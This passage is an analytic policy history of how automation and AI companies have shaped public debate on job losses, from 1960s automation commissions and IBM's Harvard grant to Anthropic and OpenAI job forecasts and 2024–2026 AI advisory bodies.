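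Economists at the Labor Department accepted that 1.5 to 2 million jobs disappeared every year but said most of these losses had little to do with automation. They pointed to bankruptcies, obsolete factories and customers switching to other products. Meanwhile, employers were creating 2.5 to 3.5 million jobs a year. The economists put the average loss in manufacturing between 1950 and 1960 at 187,000 jobs a year, or about 3,600 a week. According to Ben Seligman in Commentary, the department's Bureau of Labor Statistics had estimated that factories lost more than a million jobs between 1953 and 1959. That comes to at least 3,200 a week.

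Both official figures are less than a tenth of Snyder's. They cover only factories, not offices or farms, and probably could not include the silent firings he described. His total may therefore have been less wrong than it looks, but he had no way of showing it.

The optimists' claim that automation made more jobs than it destroyed was not much better supported. Willard Wirtz, the Secretary of Labor, said he was convinced of it, but that its wording was so muddled as to be "barely rational". Robinson could find no good statistics behind it either. Bell, who sat with Snyder on President Johnson's national commission on automation, told him, "Nobody knows a damn thing about it".

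Events did not bear out Snyder's warnings. In the late 1950s, pessimists expected unemployment of 10 percent in 1965, but it was under 5 percent at the start of that year. Manufacturers had added more than a million production workers in the previous three years, after cutting nearly 300,000 in the three years before that. Tom Kleene reported in the same newspaper that Henry Ford II said none of Ford's stamping plants was as automated as when the company built it, because buyers wanted too many different models.

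In January 1965, *Look*, *Fortune* and *The New York Times* all published reassuring articles within a few days of one another. The "Notebook" column in the left-wing magazine *Dissent* called this a "counterattack" and accused the writers of distorting the facts. Snyder died that April, according to the commission's report, *Technology and the American Economy*, published ten months later. His figure probably harmed his cause somewhat in the end. Reporters could easily refute it, and after that there was less reason to ask about the older, unskilled workers he had worried about.

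### Robots and the minimum wage

In 1965, Yale Brozen told people to fear the minimum wage instead of automation. In 2013, while fast-food workers were demanding $15 an hour, the Employment Policies Institute, a Washington think tank, warned of both in an advertisement it bought in The Wall Street Journal. Latin Post's *Fast Food Worker Wage Increase Update* (2014) quotes its warning that a $15 wage would mean "fewer entry-level jobs and more automated alternatives", even in the kitchen. (The Employment Policies Institute shares its initials with the union-backed Economic Policy Institute, which takes the opposite position on minimum wages.)

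Richard Berman, whose public relations firm has long run the institute, made the same case in a newspaper article. Berman (2018) wrote that "entry-level workers will be the first left behind" if unskilled labour keeps getting more expensive. Critics say restaurant companies fund the institute. As a charity, it does not have to name its donors, so the public cannot tell how much of its money comes from restaurants. Restaurant owners would gain from the policy it recommends.

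The reasoning is sound but incomplete. Suppose a machine costs $12,000 a year and saves 1,000 hours of work. An employer paying $10 an hour would lose $2,000 a year by buying it, while one paying $15 would save $3,000. If the price of the machine falls to $9,000 a year, the employer paying $10 would also save money. Keeping wages low can delay the purchase, but it does not protect the job for long if machines keep getting cheaper.

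The threatened job losses have mostly not happened in restaurants. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and DePaul University found that minimum wage increases between 2000 and 2008 led to little immediate replacement of workers by technology, according to Fortune (2016). The average restaurant had slightly more workers in 2015 than in 2001, according to the National Restaurant Association, which opposes minimum wage increases and so had no motive to play down the danger.

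In a study described by Fortune (2026), Erik Brynjolfsson and his co-authors linked higher minimum wages to greater use of industrial robots and called the effects "economically meaningful".

California's $20 minimum wage for fast-food workers revived the argument. Kerry Jackson of the Pacific Research Institute, another think tank, told National Review he suspected the law would hasten the arrival of robots. Sam Zietz, the chief executive of the kiosk maker Grubbrr, welcomed the law, telling Restaurant Dive that it had made ordering kiosks "a need-to-have overnight". However, he also said that kiosks mainly free staff for other tasks. When the chain Dave's Hot Chicken tested kiosks in California, it found no significant saving in labour.

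### Forecasts from the AI companies

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that year that many jobs would disappear completely.

Both men had softened their warnings by the spring of 2026. At a conference in Sydney in late May, Altman admitted that the white-collar losses he had expected had not arrived and that his instincts about AI's economic effects had been wrong, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (2026). Amodei, appearing that month with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, argued that if AI automates 90 percent of a piece of work, the remaining 10 percent can create new demand for people and make each of them several times more productive.

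In July Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that the company's researchers "don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, treated this as contradicting chief executive Amodei's forecast of severe job losses. The two statements don't quite conflict, because McCrory was describing the present and Amodei's forecast runs to 2030, but Anthropic should still explain how they fit together.

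Amodei retreated only partly. In a policy essay in June he wrote that he did not want to be a prophet of doom and had given his earlier warning so that policymakers could prepare. But he still thought large and lasting job losses quite likely, even if everyone tried to limit the harm, and suggested they might be inherent in a technology that copies so much of human thinking. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised the essay in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026).

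In September Anthropic set out three levels of disruption to the American job market, and the press led with the dramatic possibilities. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) gave the period as four years, and *Anthropic says AI could bring both 15% growth and mass unemployment* (Euronews, 2026) put both outcomes at 2030. Losing one in five white-collar jobs would be a larger loss than the 2025 forecast of losing half of entry-level white-collar jobs if entry-level jobs make up less than two-fifths of the total.

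By November the original warning was back in the news, and reporters handled it loosely. Puri (2026), *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*, describes a threat to "some" entry-level white-collar jobs. *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Wipe Out 50% of White-Collar Jobs* (Ishtiaque, 2026) appeared on a cryptocurrency site whose own summary of the article refers to disrupting "half of entry-level white-collar jobs". The headline omits "entry-level" and changes "disrupt" to "wipe out", which makes the forecast much worse than the one Amodei had made.

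Most of the June essay is about what governments should do. Amodei divides his proposals into ways to slow the shock and ways to share the gains, and begins with better official statistics on AI's effect on work. The table lists his other proposals and who would probably bear the cost of each.

| Proposal | How it would work | Who would probably pay |
|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance | Tops up the pay of people whom AI has forced into worse-paid jobs | Taxpayers |
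| Retention tax credits | Cut the taxes of employers who keep their staff | Taxpayers |
| Training grants and job matching | Help displaced workers find and learn new work | Taxpayers |
| Universal basic income | Gives everyone a regular payment if demand for human labour falls for good | AI companies and investors, through new or higher taxes |
| Universal capital accounts | Give everyone a share in the wealth that AI creates | Depends on the design |

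Anthropic also funds research on jobs through its Economic Futures Program. Amodei says the company wants to help customers find new revenue and get more from their existing staff instead of simply cutting labour costs, but customers will make that choice.

### A warning from the 1960s and one from 2025

Snyder was talking about the present, so good employment data could have settled whether he was right. Amodei's forecast has until May 2030 to come true. The early end of his range, one year, passed in May 2026 with unemployment far below 10 percent.

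The two warnings are similar in size. In a labour force of about 170 million, a rise in unemployment from about 4 percent to 10 percent, the low end of Amodei's range, would put roughly 10 million more Americans out of work, or around 40,000 a week over five years. Wallstreetcn reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI had eliminated a net 16,000 jobs a month over the previous year, mostly affecting young and entry-level workers. That is about 3,700 a week, close to what the Labor Department found in the factories of the 1950s. Each warning is about eleven times the measured rate.

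The comparison is rough because Snyder's figure was for jobs lost before counting any new ones, while Amodei's is for people still without work after the economy has adjusted, which is a much stronger claim. The labour force has also more than doubled since 1962, so the same weekly number is a smaller share of it.

The bigger difference is in the machines. Few firms ever bought a TransfeRobot, and the man who said it could displace three million workers saw his company abandon it. Firms across the economy already use AI models, and the models improve every few months. Their effect on jobs could plausibly increase elevenfold by 2030, which was never plausible for a robot that workers programmed with a cardboard template. The failure of Snyder's warning is therefore weak evidence against Amodei's, although it is a good reason to ask any maker for the data behind its forecast.

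### Why a company would warn about its own product

A manufacturer might warn of job losses because it expects them and thinks people should know, even if the warning hurts its business. Critics often suspect that such warnings are advertising, since a machine that threatens millions of jobs sounds powerful. The manufacturer may also want to persuade governments to choose a remedy it can accept. These motives can coexist, and outsiders cannot observe them directly, but each should leave different evidence.

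Amodei does fairly well by the standards of an honest speaker, who should keep warning when it is inconvenient, publish findings that do not suit him, and support measures that would cost him money. In mid-2026 his company and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and 凤凰网, citing Business Insider, reports that industry leaders were starting to talk about productivity instead of unemployment. Amodei also softened his language, but he did not withdraw his forecast, and he backed higher taxes on capital gains and AI companies. McCrory was free to publish a finding that made his chief executive look alarmist.

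However, the taxes would come only after demand for human labour had fallen permanently, when Anthropic would presumably be extremely rich. It is easy to support a future tax in an essay, so a company's lobbying and election spending are better evidence of its position.

Altman also deserves some credit for admitting that AI will do less harm than he had feared, but this was easy to admit when he was about to sell shares in an AI company.

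The best evidence that the warnings were advertising would be internal documents in which staff planned them as a way to win customers or investors. No such document seems to be public for either US Industries or Anthropic, so the case rests on how well the warnings also work as sales pitches, and some work very well. Shelley's figure of three million displaced workers was a threat to those workers, but it also told employers that they could save on labor. Snyder's claim that automated equipment needed very little maintenance implied few jobs for mechanics and low running costs for factory owners. An executive who hears that AI could do half of all entry-level office work may well want to buy it.

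The timing in 2026 fits badly with the idea that AI companies warned of mass unemployment to impress investors, because they toned down the warnings as their share sales approached. Wallstreetcn cites the planned listings and growing public hostility to AI among the reasons for the change. Perhaps frightening forecasts appeal to venture capitalists early on but hurt a company later, when it needs the support of pension funds and voters. Comparing what executives say in interviews with what they write in documents for investors, where a false statement can bring a lawsuit, could help test this.

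Proof of a marketing motive would not show that a forecast is wrong. Shelley was advertising, but he was wrong because the robot could not do what he said. A company whose machine really could replace half of all junior office workers would also have every reason to advertise it.

The wish to influence policy is the easiest motive to find evidence for, because the proposals are public. A company with this motive would be expected to pair its warnings with proposals that leave it free to sell its products and put most of the cost on others. The Employment Policies Institute fits this pattern almost perfectly. It warned about robots and called for low wages, but proposed no limits on robots.

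Snyder fits less well. He put some of his company's money into the foundation and shared the foundation with a union, which is more than most of his fellow manufacturers did. Yet retraining also left US Industries free to sell as many machines as it could. Others at the time wanted more. In Canada, the United Electrical Workers asked the government to license automation so it could control when companies introduced new machines, and to make employers consult their workers first.

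Most of Amodei's proposals on jobs would compensate people after employers had replaced them. He would tax the proceeds of AI if it made human labour permanently less valuable, which would cost his company some money. The proposal that comes closest to slowing the replacement is a tax credit for employers who keep their staff, which taxpayers would fund.

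## Seats on official commissions

John Snyder testified at the first congressional hearings on automation in 1955, and ten years later he sat on a national commission that Congress had created to study it. Testifying and taking a seat are the obvious ways for a company to take part in an official inquiry, but it can also advise the government beforehand on the inquiry's powers and membership, which trade associations do well.

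### The hearings of 1955

The subcommittee that ran the 1955 hearings heard 27 people over nine days. *Automation and Technological Change* lists thirteen witnesses from companies, including General Electric, Ford and the Pennsylvania Railroad, six from unions, and eight who were officials, academics or independent experts. Nobody appeared as a displaced worker. Some of the company witnesses sold the machines that worried people, including Snyder and M. A. Hollengreen, who ran a toolmaking firm and was president of the machine-tool makers' trade association.

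None of the 27 opposed automation, which the subcommittee found "highly gratifying". The union leaders wanted retraining, relocation and severance pay for people who lost their jobs. Most industry witnesses thought demand for new products would be so great that the working week would hardly shrink, while the union witnesses expected it to keep getting shorter.

The subcommittee had set out to study lost jobs, but its members were most disturbed by a threatened shortage of scientists, technicians and skilled workers. Such a shortage is typically a concern of employers, who were the largest group of witnesses. Still, almost every witness shared the concern, and figures showing that the Soviet Union was training engineers nearly twice as fast as the United States would have alarmed Congress in 1955 regardless of who testified.

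The members recommended no major economic legislation, because the Employment Act of 1946 already committed the government to high employment. They told employers to weigh the cost of displacing and retraining workers against the savings from their machines, but proposed nothing to require it.

### How business and labour shaped the 1964 law

By the early 1960s unemployment was higher and the unions were more worried. In 1961 President Kennedy set up an advisory committee on labour and management, with seven seats for each side and five for the public, and put automation on its agenda. In 1964 President Johnson asked Congress for a separate commission to find ways to get "maximum benefits with the least possible harmful effects" from new technology.

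The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses of all kinds, supported the proposed commission in a letter printed in the U.S. Senate's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964), but asked for changes to the bill. It wanted five of the fourteen members to come from industry and five from labour, with recognised organisations on each side nominating them. It wanted the commission to be able to request documents and witnesses but not demand them, and to make recommendations to state and local governments too. It also asked Congress to cap the commission's budget, drop a planned advisory committee of government departments, and take "automation" out of the commission's name because it was "a much-maligned word".

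The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, asked for the commission to have the power to summon witnesses and a budget of at least $2 million. Leaders of one member union, the Office Employes International Union, went much further and wanted a commission with adequate power to regulate the introduction of equipment that might displace workers.

Business did rather better than labour in the final text, the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 88-444* (1964). The commission could hold hearings but not compel anyone to attend, and it could spend no more than $1 million. It could make recommendations to all levels of government, as the Chamber had asked. The Chamber lost on the departmental committee and on the five guaranteed seats, because the law guaranteed management and labour only two each and left the choice of members to the President and the Senate. The law kept the word "automation"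 but put "technology" before it.

The Chamber was only partly responsible for the commission's lack of subpoena power. Emile Benoit of Columbia University, who wanted the inquiry kept as free as possible from vested interests, also told the senators that he could not see why the power was necessary. Lawrence Williams of Cornell thought that even full access to companies' plans would allow only rough guesses about future jobs. Without subpoena power, the commission would be unable to make companies disclose what they planned to automate.

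The law gave it five tasks: to assess the past effects and likely pace of technological change, describe the effect on jobs over the next ten years, identify community needs that new technology could meet, suggest how to direct technology towards them, and recommend what governments should do, including ways to share the costs to displaced workers. It had to report by the start of 1966.

### The fourteen members

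The table shows the final membership.

| Background | Members |
|---|---|
| Industry | Patrick Haggerty (Texas Instruments), Edwin Land (Polaroid), Philip Sporn (American Electric Power), Thomas J. Watson Jr. (IBM, replacing Snyder) |
| Unions | Joseph Beirne (Communications Workers), Albert Hayes (Machinists), Walter Reuther (Auto Workers) |
| Universities | Howard Bowen (chairman, economist), Robert Solow (economist), Daniel Bell (sociologist), Benjamin Aaron (labour law) |
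| Other public members | Anna Rosenberg Hoffman (consultant and former defence official), Robert Ryan (regional development), Whitney Young (National Urban League, a civil rights organisation) |

Industry had four of the fourteen seats, one more than the unions. Reuther and Beirne had testified alongside Snyder in 1955, and Hayes's union had set up the retraining foundation with Snyder's company.

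Snyder died on 24 April 1965, after about three months of meetings, and Watson took the seat on 31 July. This probably changed the balance more than replacing one member usually would, because the pessimists lost the one industrialist who agreed with them. Watson's company was the leading maker of computers and was also paying Harvard to study technology and society.

According to the acknowledgements in the commission's report, *Technology and the American Economy*, Watson took part in the discussions but dissociated himself from every recommendation that involved computers, because IBM made and sold them. One of these recommendations was for a national computer system to match workers with jobs, for which IBM would have been an obvious supplier. Any employer could have had a terminal on the premises.

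Watson's recusal was decent, but it covered the smaller part of IBM's interest. The members also had to judge whether computers were so different from earlier machines that they would cause mass unemployment. If they had said yes, people might have called for taxes or limits on computers, which would have cost IBM far more than one lost contract. Watson did not recuse himself from that question, and he could not have done so without leaving the commission. Haggerty had a similar interest, since Texas Instruments made electronic components for computers, and the acknowledgements mention no recusal by him.

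The commission's members met for two days a month from January 1965, heard witnesses and commissioned outside studies. They published the studies, which fill most of the 1,787 pages of appendices, but endorsed none of them. Trade associations and unions helped with information, and NAM got praise in return. The commission thought NAM's programme for collecting and circulating case studies of how companies had dealt with manpower problems could be "very valuable" to the country.

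### What they found

The members rejected both the claim that machines would soon make paid work obsolete and the claim that there was nothing to worry about. Output per hour worked in the private economy had grown by about 2 percent a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War, and by 3.2 percent a year from 1947 to 1965. Output per hour doubles in about 36 years at the old rate and in 24 at 3 percent. But much of the acceleration came from farming, and outside agriculture the rate had risen only from 2 percent to 2.5.

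The commission also looked at how quickly inventions reached the market. Frank Lynn studied 20 major innovations for it and found that the average time from basic discovery to commercial launch had fallen from 37 years in the early twentieth century to 14 after 1945. Edwin Mansfield studied 12 innovations in four industries and found only a slight and unclear tendency for new methods to spread faster than before. The members concluded that the pace had increased, but without a sharp break. They thought a sharp break was unlikely in the next ten years, and that any discovery that would matter much by 1976 was probably already in development.

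The forecast held up fairly well. American productivity growth slowed in the 1970s instead of accelerating, and there was no wave of technological unemployment. The commission projected 88.7 million jobs for 1975, assuming 3 percent unemployment. The actual number was about 86 million, in a year of deep recession.

The members used the same arithmetic as Bell to explain unemployment, but allowed for shorter hours. With the labour force growing by 1.5 percent a year, output per hour by 2.8 percent, and hours falling by 0.3 percent, the economy had to grow by 4.0 percent a year to hold unemployment steady. Between 1953 and 1960 it grew by 2.4 percent a year, so unemployment rose. Since 1960 it had grown by slightly more than 4.5 percent a year, and unemployment had fallen from 5.6 percent to 4.1. The commission wrote that "technology eliminates jobs, not work", and that the government had a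 duty to keep demand high enough for new jobs to replace the lost ones.

They slightly overstated the argument when they said that an extra 0.4 percent of growth a year would have been enough to stop the rise in unemployment in the 1950s. As they admit in a footnote, this assumes that productivity would have grown no faster than it did in those sluggish years. If productivity had grown at its post-war trend, the economy would have needed about 1.6 percent more growth a year. But the main claim does not depend on the 0.4 percent figure, and the fall in unemployment after 1960 is good evidence for that claim.

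The members were less reassuring about who would be harmed. In 1964, unemployment among non-white workers was 9.8 percent, about twice the rate for white workers. If non-white workers kept the same share of each occupation, their unemployment rate in 1975 would be more than five times the national rate, because many of them worked in occupations that were growing slowly or disappearing.

### Government jobs and an income floor

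The commission's members wanted the government to act as employer of last resort for people who could not find work even in a strong economy. They proposed a five-year programme of jobs in hospitals, schools, parks and similar places, starting with about $2 billion for 500,000 full-time jobs, enough for roughly one in six of the people then unemployed. They estimated that public services could eventually use 5.3 million people with limited skills.

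The members asked Congress to give "serious study" to a minimum income, or negative income tax, for families who could not live on their earnings. If the government set a line at $3,000 a year and paid each family half the gap between its income and the line, a family with $1,000 would receive another $1,000. If it earned $500 more, the payment would fall by $250, so the family would keep half the extra money. Under the welfare rules of the time, a family could lose a dollar of benefit for every dollar it earned. The members cited costs of $2 billion to more than $20 billion a year, depending on the design.

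They also recommended free public education for two years after high school, higher unemployment benefits, and government research into cheaper housing. They wanted unemployment at 3.5 percent or lower by the start of 1967.

Nobody attached a footnote opposing either the jobs programme or the minimum income. There were plenty of footnotes on other subjects:

- Beirne, Hayes and Reuther, joined by Hoffman and Young, said the text lacked urgency. Sporn and Haggerty said it gave too little credit to the benefits of technology.
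- Sporn and Haggerty opposed a federal takeover of the state employment services. They also objected to improving working conditions at the expense of productivity.
- Sporn thought a permanent body to study national goals would be a denial of "the essence of a free society". The three union leaders, with Bell and Young, wanted to go further and have voluntary national economic planning, as some European countries did.
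- The union leaders and Young wanted federal minimum standards for welfare payments until the minimum income arrived.

The commissioners did not always divide this way. Sporn and Haggerty joined all three union leaders in criticising a proposed tax credit for education because it would do little for the poorest workers. Land and Watson, the other two industrialists, signed no footnotes.

The footnotes do not cover working hours, a subject that had divided employers from unions in 1955. Johnson had specially asked the members to consider it, but after spending many hours on it they failed to agree and decided that "no useful purpose would be served by documenting our differences".

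### Did the industry members shape the result?

People who suspect that the industry members influenced the report can point to a remark in the introduction that there should be "no thought of deliberately slowing down" technological progress. This is weak evidence, because the introduction was written by the chairman, Bowen, who was a university president rather than an industrialist, and according to a note it is not part of the official report. The official text contains a similar claim, that constant displacement of workers is "the price of a dynamic economy" and that history suggests it is worth accepting. But the union members signed that too, and in 1955 union leaders had not wanted to slow automation either. The commission did not adopt the Office Employes' proposal to regulate new equipment, which was on the Senate's record, and none of the commission's fourteen members came from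 that union.

The commission's reassuring conclusion about unemployment suited IBM and Texas Instruments, but the boom of 1965 explains it better. Congress cut taxes in early 1964, and unemployment fell from 5.4 percent to about 4 percent while companies went on installing machines. This was close to a direct test of whether weak spending or machines had caused the earlier unemployment. Solow, a leading economist, could see this without Watson pointing it out. The growing war in Vietnam also added to demand by the end of 1965, which makes the test slightly less clean.

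The welfare proposals are also evidence against the idea that business controlled the commission. They included a guaranteed income and half a million new government jobs, which trade associations did not usually ask for. The members also said the new jobs should pay at least the minimum wage, with a possible exemption for young people. Yale Brozen, who blamed minimum wages for unemployment among the unskilled, would have recommended the opposite.

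Industry's influence shows more clearly in the division of costs. Taxpayers would have paid for the public jobs, the minimum income and the education. The members' recommendations were usually much milder where employers would have had to pay or give up some control. They urged companies to give notice of plant closures, while noting that the United States was the only industrialised country that let large plants close without it. They took no position on whether companies were moving fast enough to protect workers' pension rights. The Auto Workers had suggested putting half of each firm's investment tax credit into a fund for workers displaced by its machines, and the members, in a footnote, referred the idea to the Treasury for study. Amodei's 2026 proposals also tend towards compensation paid mostly from public funds.

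The pattern has exceptions. The members wanted higher unemployment benefits, which would have raised employers' payroll taxes, and they wanted companies to pay for cleaning up the water they polluted. The pattern also has an innocent explanation. The members wanted a text that all fourteen could sign, so each side could block what hurt it most. The industrialists lost nothing very large. The unions lost shorter hours but got proposals they had wanted for years. The minutes and drafts of the monthly meetings would be much better evidence than the final text because they would show who removed what.

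A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought this search for agreement had done real damage. The reviewer wrote that the commission had offered imaginative cures without asking the hardest question, how workers and the owners of machines would share income. The reviewer imagined a 1907 commission on jobs for horses, which would have forecast steady growth and could not have used tax cuts to save the horses from the tractor.

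The reviewer was a little unfair to claim that the members had carefully avoided the term "technological unemployment", which appears in the opening paragraph of the chapter on the subject. But the main criticism is right. The members showed that higher spending could restore jobs when machines did part of the work, but said little about machines that could do nearly all of it. This is excusable, because Congress had asked them only about the next ten years.

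### What became of the proposals

The commission could only recommend. Several of its ideas eventually became law in some form, usually years later and with other sponsors.

| Proposal in 1966 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Public jobs for people who cannot find work | Congress paid for public service jobs from 1971 and ended the programme in the early 1980s |
| Minimum income | The government ran trials from 1968. The House passed President Nixon's version in 1970, but the Senate did not. A tax credit of 1975 helps only people who work |
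| Unemployment of 3.5 percent by the start of 1967 | It was 3.9 percent in January 1967 and reached 3.5 percent in 1968 |
| Federal employment service | The states still run the local offices |
| Study of insurance for private pensions | Congress created the insurance in 1974 |
| Notice of large plant closures | A law of 1988 requires 60 days |

The commission does not deserve credit for most of this. Milton Friedman, a free-market economist, had proposed a negative income tax before the commission met, and the pension law followed some well-publicised failures of company schemes. The boom that supported the members' analysis also hurt their proposals, because Congress was paying for a war, worried about inflation, and had little reason to spend billions on unemployment when the rate was 4 percent.

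### The Homeland Security board of 2024

AI companies had a much larger share of the seats on the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, which the US Department of Homeland Security announced in April 2024. The board followed from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, and its job was to advise on the safe use of AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids, transport and communications. It was therefore concerned with accidents, attacks and misuse, not unemployment.

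Alejandro Mayorkas, the Secretary of Homeland Security, chaired the board and chose 22 members. Ten ran technology companies or large parts of them:

- Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google's parent Alphabet, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft
- Jensen Huang of NVIDIA and Lisa Su of AMD, which design AI chips
- Arvind Krishna of IBM, Adam Selipsky of Amazon's cloud business, Shantanu Narayen of Adobe and Chuck Robbins of Cisco

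Three more ran an airline, an oil company and a defence contractor. The remaining nine were public officials, academics and people from civil rights and policy organisations. No member came from a union. Mayorkas deliberately left out social media companies, which excluded Meta.

Companies held 13 of the 22 seats on Mayorkas's AI safety board, or 59 percent, against 29 percent on Johnson's commission. Mayorkas had a reasonable case for inviting them, because the people who build AI systems know the most about how they fail. But the conflict of interest was greater than on Johnson's commission. Watson could withdraw from a few recommendations and still be useful on education or welfare, while the ten technology executives on a board devoted to AI safety would have had to withdraw from almost all of its recommendations under the same rule.

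The department published a voluntary framework in November 2024 after consulting the board. The framework set out responsibilities for cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. Developers, for example, were to test their models for dangerous capabilities. The board was purely advisory and could not have imposed binding rules whoever sat on it, so the framework's voluntary terms are only weak evidence that companies steered the board.

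The AI board lasted about nine months. On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, President Trump revoked Biden's order, and the department ended the memberships of all its advisory committees, so the heads of some of the world's richest companies lost their seats. Unlike Johnson's commission, which was established by law and had a deadline for its report, the board depended on the support of one administration.

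### The House Democrats' commission

Members of a commission may depend on an industry's money without working in it. In December 2025 Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives, convened a five-member Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy. It is a party body of members of Congress, set up to draft policy for Democrats to pursue.

Before the commission had met, eleven advocacy groups wrote to Jeffries to complain about what they called its leaders' deep ties to large technology companies, according to Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026). They were referring to its three co-chairs, Ted Lieu of California, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina.

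In September, Goldstein (2026) used campaign finance records to report, in *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan*, that the five Democrats had received outsized support this election cycle from super PACs, executives and investors linked to AI. To Goldstein, the spending seemed intended to shape the party's response to AI, especially if Democrats won the House in November.

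Jeffries defended the commission on ABC that month, saying its purpose was to work out what needed to be done and present "an aggressive framework" on which Congress could act. Lieu and Foushee had described their aims to Axios in January. Lieu wanted a federal standard for AI, and had asked the White House and the technology industry whether they would prefer rules from 17 states or from Congress. Foushee wanted the gains from AI to reach all Americans, and cited her record on antitrust and civil rights. Lieu's and Foushee's comments came eight months before Goldstein's article and do not address the point about money.

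Lieu's aim partly overlaps with what the industry wants. Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC, is backed by technology executives and investors and had $31.5 million left at the end of June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Its affiliate for Democratic candidates, Think Big, campaigns mainly for federal rules that would override stronger state protections, according to Citation Needed. But people can want a federal standard for opposite reasons, because a strict one would give people in every state more protection than most have now, while a weak one that cancelled state laws would give many of them less.

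AI money supports more than one side of the debate over regulation. Public First, a rival network of super PACs, supports candidates from both parties who favour regulation, according to NOTUS. A total for "AI-linked" support could include money from both networks, so how the money is divided between them matters more than the total.

Money from one side could also reflect selection, since super PACs look for candidates who already agree with them. Such selection could still have shaped the commission if Jeffries chose members partly because technology donors liked them. One test for influence would be to compare any framework the commission produces with the members' bills and votes from before the money arrived. If Lieu, Gottheimer or Foushee had supported strict testing rules or strong state laws before 2025 and the framework omitted those measures, that would suggest donor influence.

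## Paying for research

While IBM's Thomas Watson sat on President Johnson's commission, the company was paying for research at Harvard. A commission reports once and disbands, but a research grant can fund books, conferences and experts for years. The experts publish under their own names, and readers may never learn who paid for the work.

A sponsor can affect the result of research by choosing the question and the researchers, supplying the data, commenting on drafts, and deciding whether to renew the grant. Some sponsors do all of these and others only provide the money, so the terms of a grant often matter more than its size.

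### From the question to the renewal

A maker of warehouse robots with money for one study could ask economists how many workers its robots have displaced or how many back injuries they have prevented. The economists could answer either question honestly, but only the first answer is likely to embarrass the company. The company can reduce that risk by funding the injury study, without putting pressure on the economists.

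A sponsor can tilt research just as quietly by choosing who does it, though some leave that choice to others. In 2019 Amazon and the National Science Foundation, a US government agency, each promised up to $10 million for research on fairness in AI, and the agency alone chose who received the money. That same year, Facebook promised the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million over five years for an institute on the ethics of AI. The Süddeutsche Zeitung, a Munich newspaper, reported that the contract named the institute's director, that the university needed Facebook's written permission to replace him, and that Facebook could stop paying early.

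A company can also influence research through the data it shares, because often only the company knows how people use its product. Outsiders may not notice what is missing. In 2021 Facebook admitted that the data it had given to academics studying misinformation left out about half of its American users. The omission seems to have been a mistake, and an Italian researcher found it only by comparing the data with a report Facebook had published.

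Sponsors' comments on drafts rarely become public. The tobacco industry is the main exception, because lawsuits forced cigarette companies to release their internal files. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* describes an article on the syndrome that Philip Morris commissioned from a consultant. His first draft called smoking near a baby an independent risk, but after company executives commented, he wrote that this risk was less well established. He kept the final say over the text, so an author's right to publish is not much protection against a sponsor's influence by itself.

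British American Tobacco went further and ghost-wrote two reports in the 1980s that named a marketing professor as editor (Davis, 2008, *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans*). The reports found that advertising bans had not reduced smoking much, and the cigarette makers' trade association helped arrange for the professor to present that finding to Congress.

A funder's last chance to influence research comes when the money runs out, and motives are especially hard to prove at that stage. Joan Donovan ran a project on media manipulation at Harvard's Kennedy School until the school closed it in August 2023. Donovan says the school did so because of her research into Meta, Facebook's parent company, which she began in October 2021. Harvard was then close to receiving $500 million from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation set up by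 Meta's founder and his wife. Quartz reports that her lawyers allege the school began to target her team after the money arrived. In its *Statement by HKS on recent news concerning allegations against the Kennedy School*, the school calls this false. It says that faculty members must lead all its research projects, that Donovan was not one, and that it had tried to find a new leader after the original one left. It would help to know whether the school also closed projects that had lost their faculty leader but had not upset a donor.

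### IBM's grant to Harvard

In 1964, IBM promised Harvard's Program on Technology and Society $5 million, worth roughly $50 million today, for ten years of research. That was five times the spending limit of the national commission on automation.

The terms were generous to the university. Hertzberg reported in *IBM Gives Harvard $5 Million Grant For Study of Effects of Automation* that a committee of ten Harvard professors and deans ran the programme and appointed its director. The first list of topics included ways to forecast new technology, its effects on labour and industry, changing skills, and international competition. Harvard also promised from the start to hold conferences to present the findings to business people and officials.

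A separate advisory committee of 29 men was to help evaluate and communicate the results. According to The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, the committee's chairman ran the consulting firm McKinsey, and its members included executives from Xerox, Lockheed, Polaroid and Continental Oil. Two union leaders, George Meany and Walter Reuther, were also members.

The committee of professors chose Emmanuel Mesthene as director. He had worked at RAND, a think tank that did much of its research for the US Air Force. The programme's report for 1965–66 said large parts of the population were unlikely to lose their jobs, and found no evidence that automation was steadily shrinking the labour force. The national commission took the same view.

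The programme became notorious for concluding, in its fourth annual report, that technology gave most Americans more personal choice, wider experience and a stronger sense of their own worth than people had ever had. *Technology Makes Us 'Individuals'*, a student reporter's article in The Harvard Crimson in early 1969, summed this up as "Science is good for you". Mesthene said that no eighteenth-century factory worker had felt the individual worth that lay behind the demands of people in America's urban ghettos.

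The group also had worries. Edward Shils, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, thought that people with a higher opinion of themselves would demand more of governments whose authority was declining, which made public disorder more likely. Mesthene warned that the country would have to rely more on "technocrats", and that citizens would struggle to hold them to account unless they worked harder to understand what the technocrats did.

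### McDermott's attack

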